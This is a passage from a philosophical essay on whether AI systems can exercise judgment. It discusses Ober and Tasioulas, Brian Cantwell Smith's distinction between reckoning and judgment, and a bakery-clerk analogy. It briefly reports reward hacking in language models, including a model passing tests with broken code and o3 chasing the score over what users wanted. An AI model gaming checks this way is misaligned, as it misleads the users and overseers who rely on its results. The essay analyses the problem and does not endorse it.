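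One problem with a perfect intelligent tool is that it would help Victor take over the treasury if he asked. A system that refused because the plan would harm the citizens would not be acting as a tool. Ober and Tasioulas would rely on democratic politics and good regulation to control how people use such tools. That is reasonable, but it makes a tool only as safe as the people in charge of it. In its constitution, Anthropic accepts the other risk, that a system which makes its own ethical judgements may get them wrong.

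### Reckoning and judgment

Ober and Tasioulas mention the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith as having similar ideas. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers do superbly, from judgment, which is careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. He thinks judgment requires treating one's ideas as answerable to a real world and caring about getting that world right. He takes this partly from the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn".

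A clerk who keeps a bakery's supply record might add and subtract without error, and believe there are forty sacks of flour because the record lists forty. Another clerk might notice that the bakers have been making more bread than usual, check the storeroom and find twelve. She may be worse at arithmetic, but she keeps the record because it matters whether the bakery has any flour.

Smith wrote the book before reward hacking in language models became a common worry, but his distinction describes it well. A model that gets a passing score for a program that doesn't work has treated the record as what matters. The distinction differs slightly from Aristotle's, though. Victor cares whether the money for the aqueduct is really there, so he might have much of what Smith wants and still have the wrong ends, which is presumably why Smith adds ethical commitment.

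The functionalist will say that the second clerk's concern consists in what she does and would do. She looks for evidence that could prove her wrong, and she would rather report a shortage than a false total. A machine could be built to behave like this, and researchers could measure how far it did. Smith would probably answer that a machine could do all this without anything mattering to it. If the functionalist asks what more there is to the clerk's caring, one possible answer is that she has a life that can go well or badly, and will have a miserable week if the bread runs out. If caring requires that, no amount of careful checking would be enough, and the question becomes whether a machine could have a good of its own. But o3's reward hacking would fail even the functionalist's test, since o3 pursued the score when doing so no longer served what users wanted.
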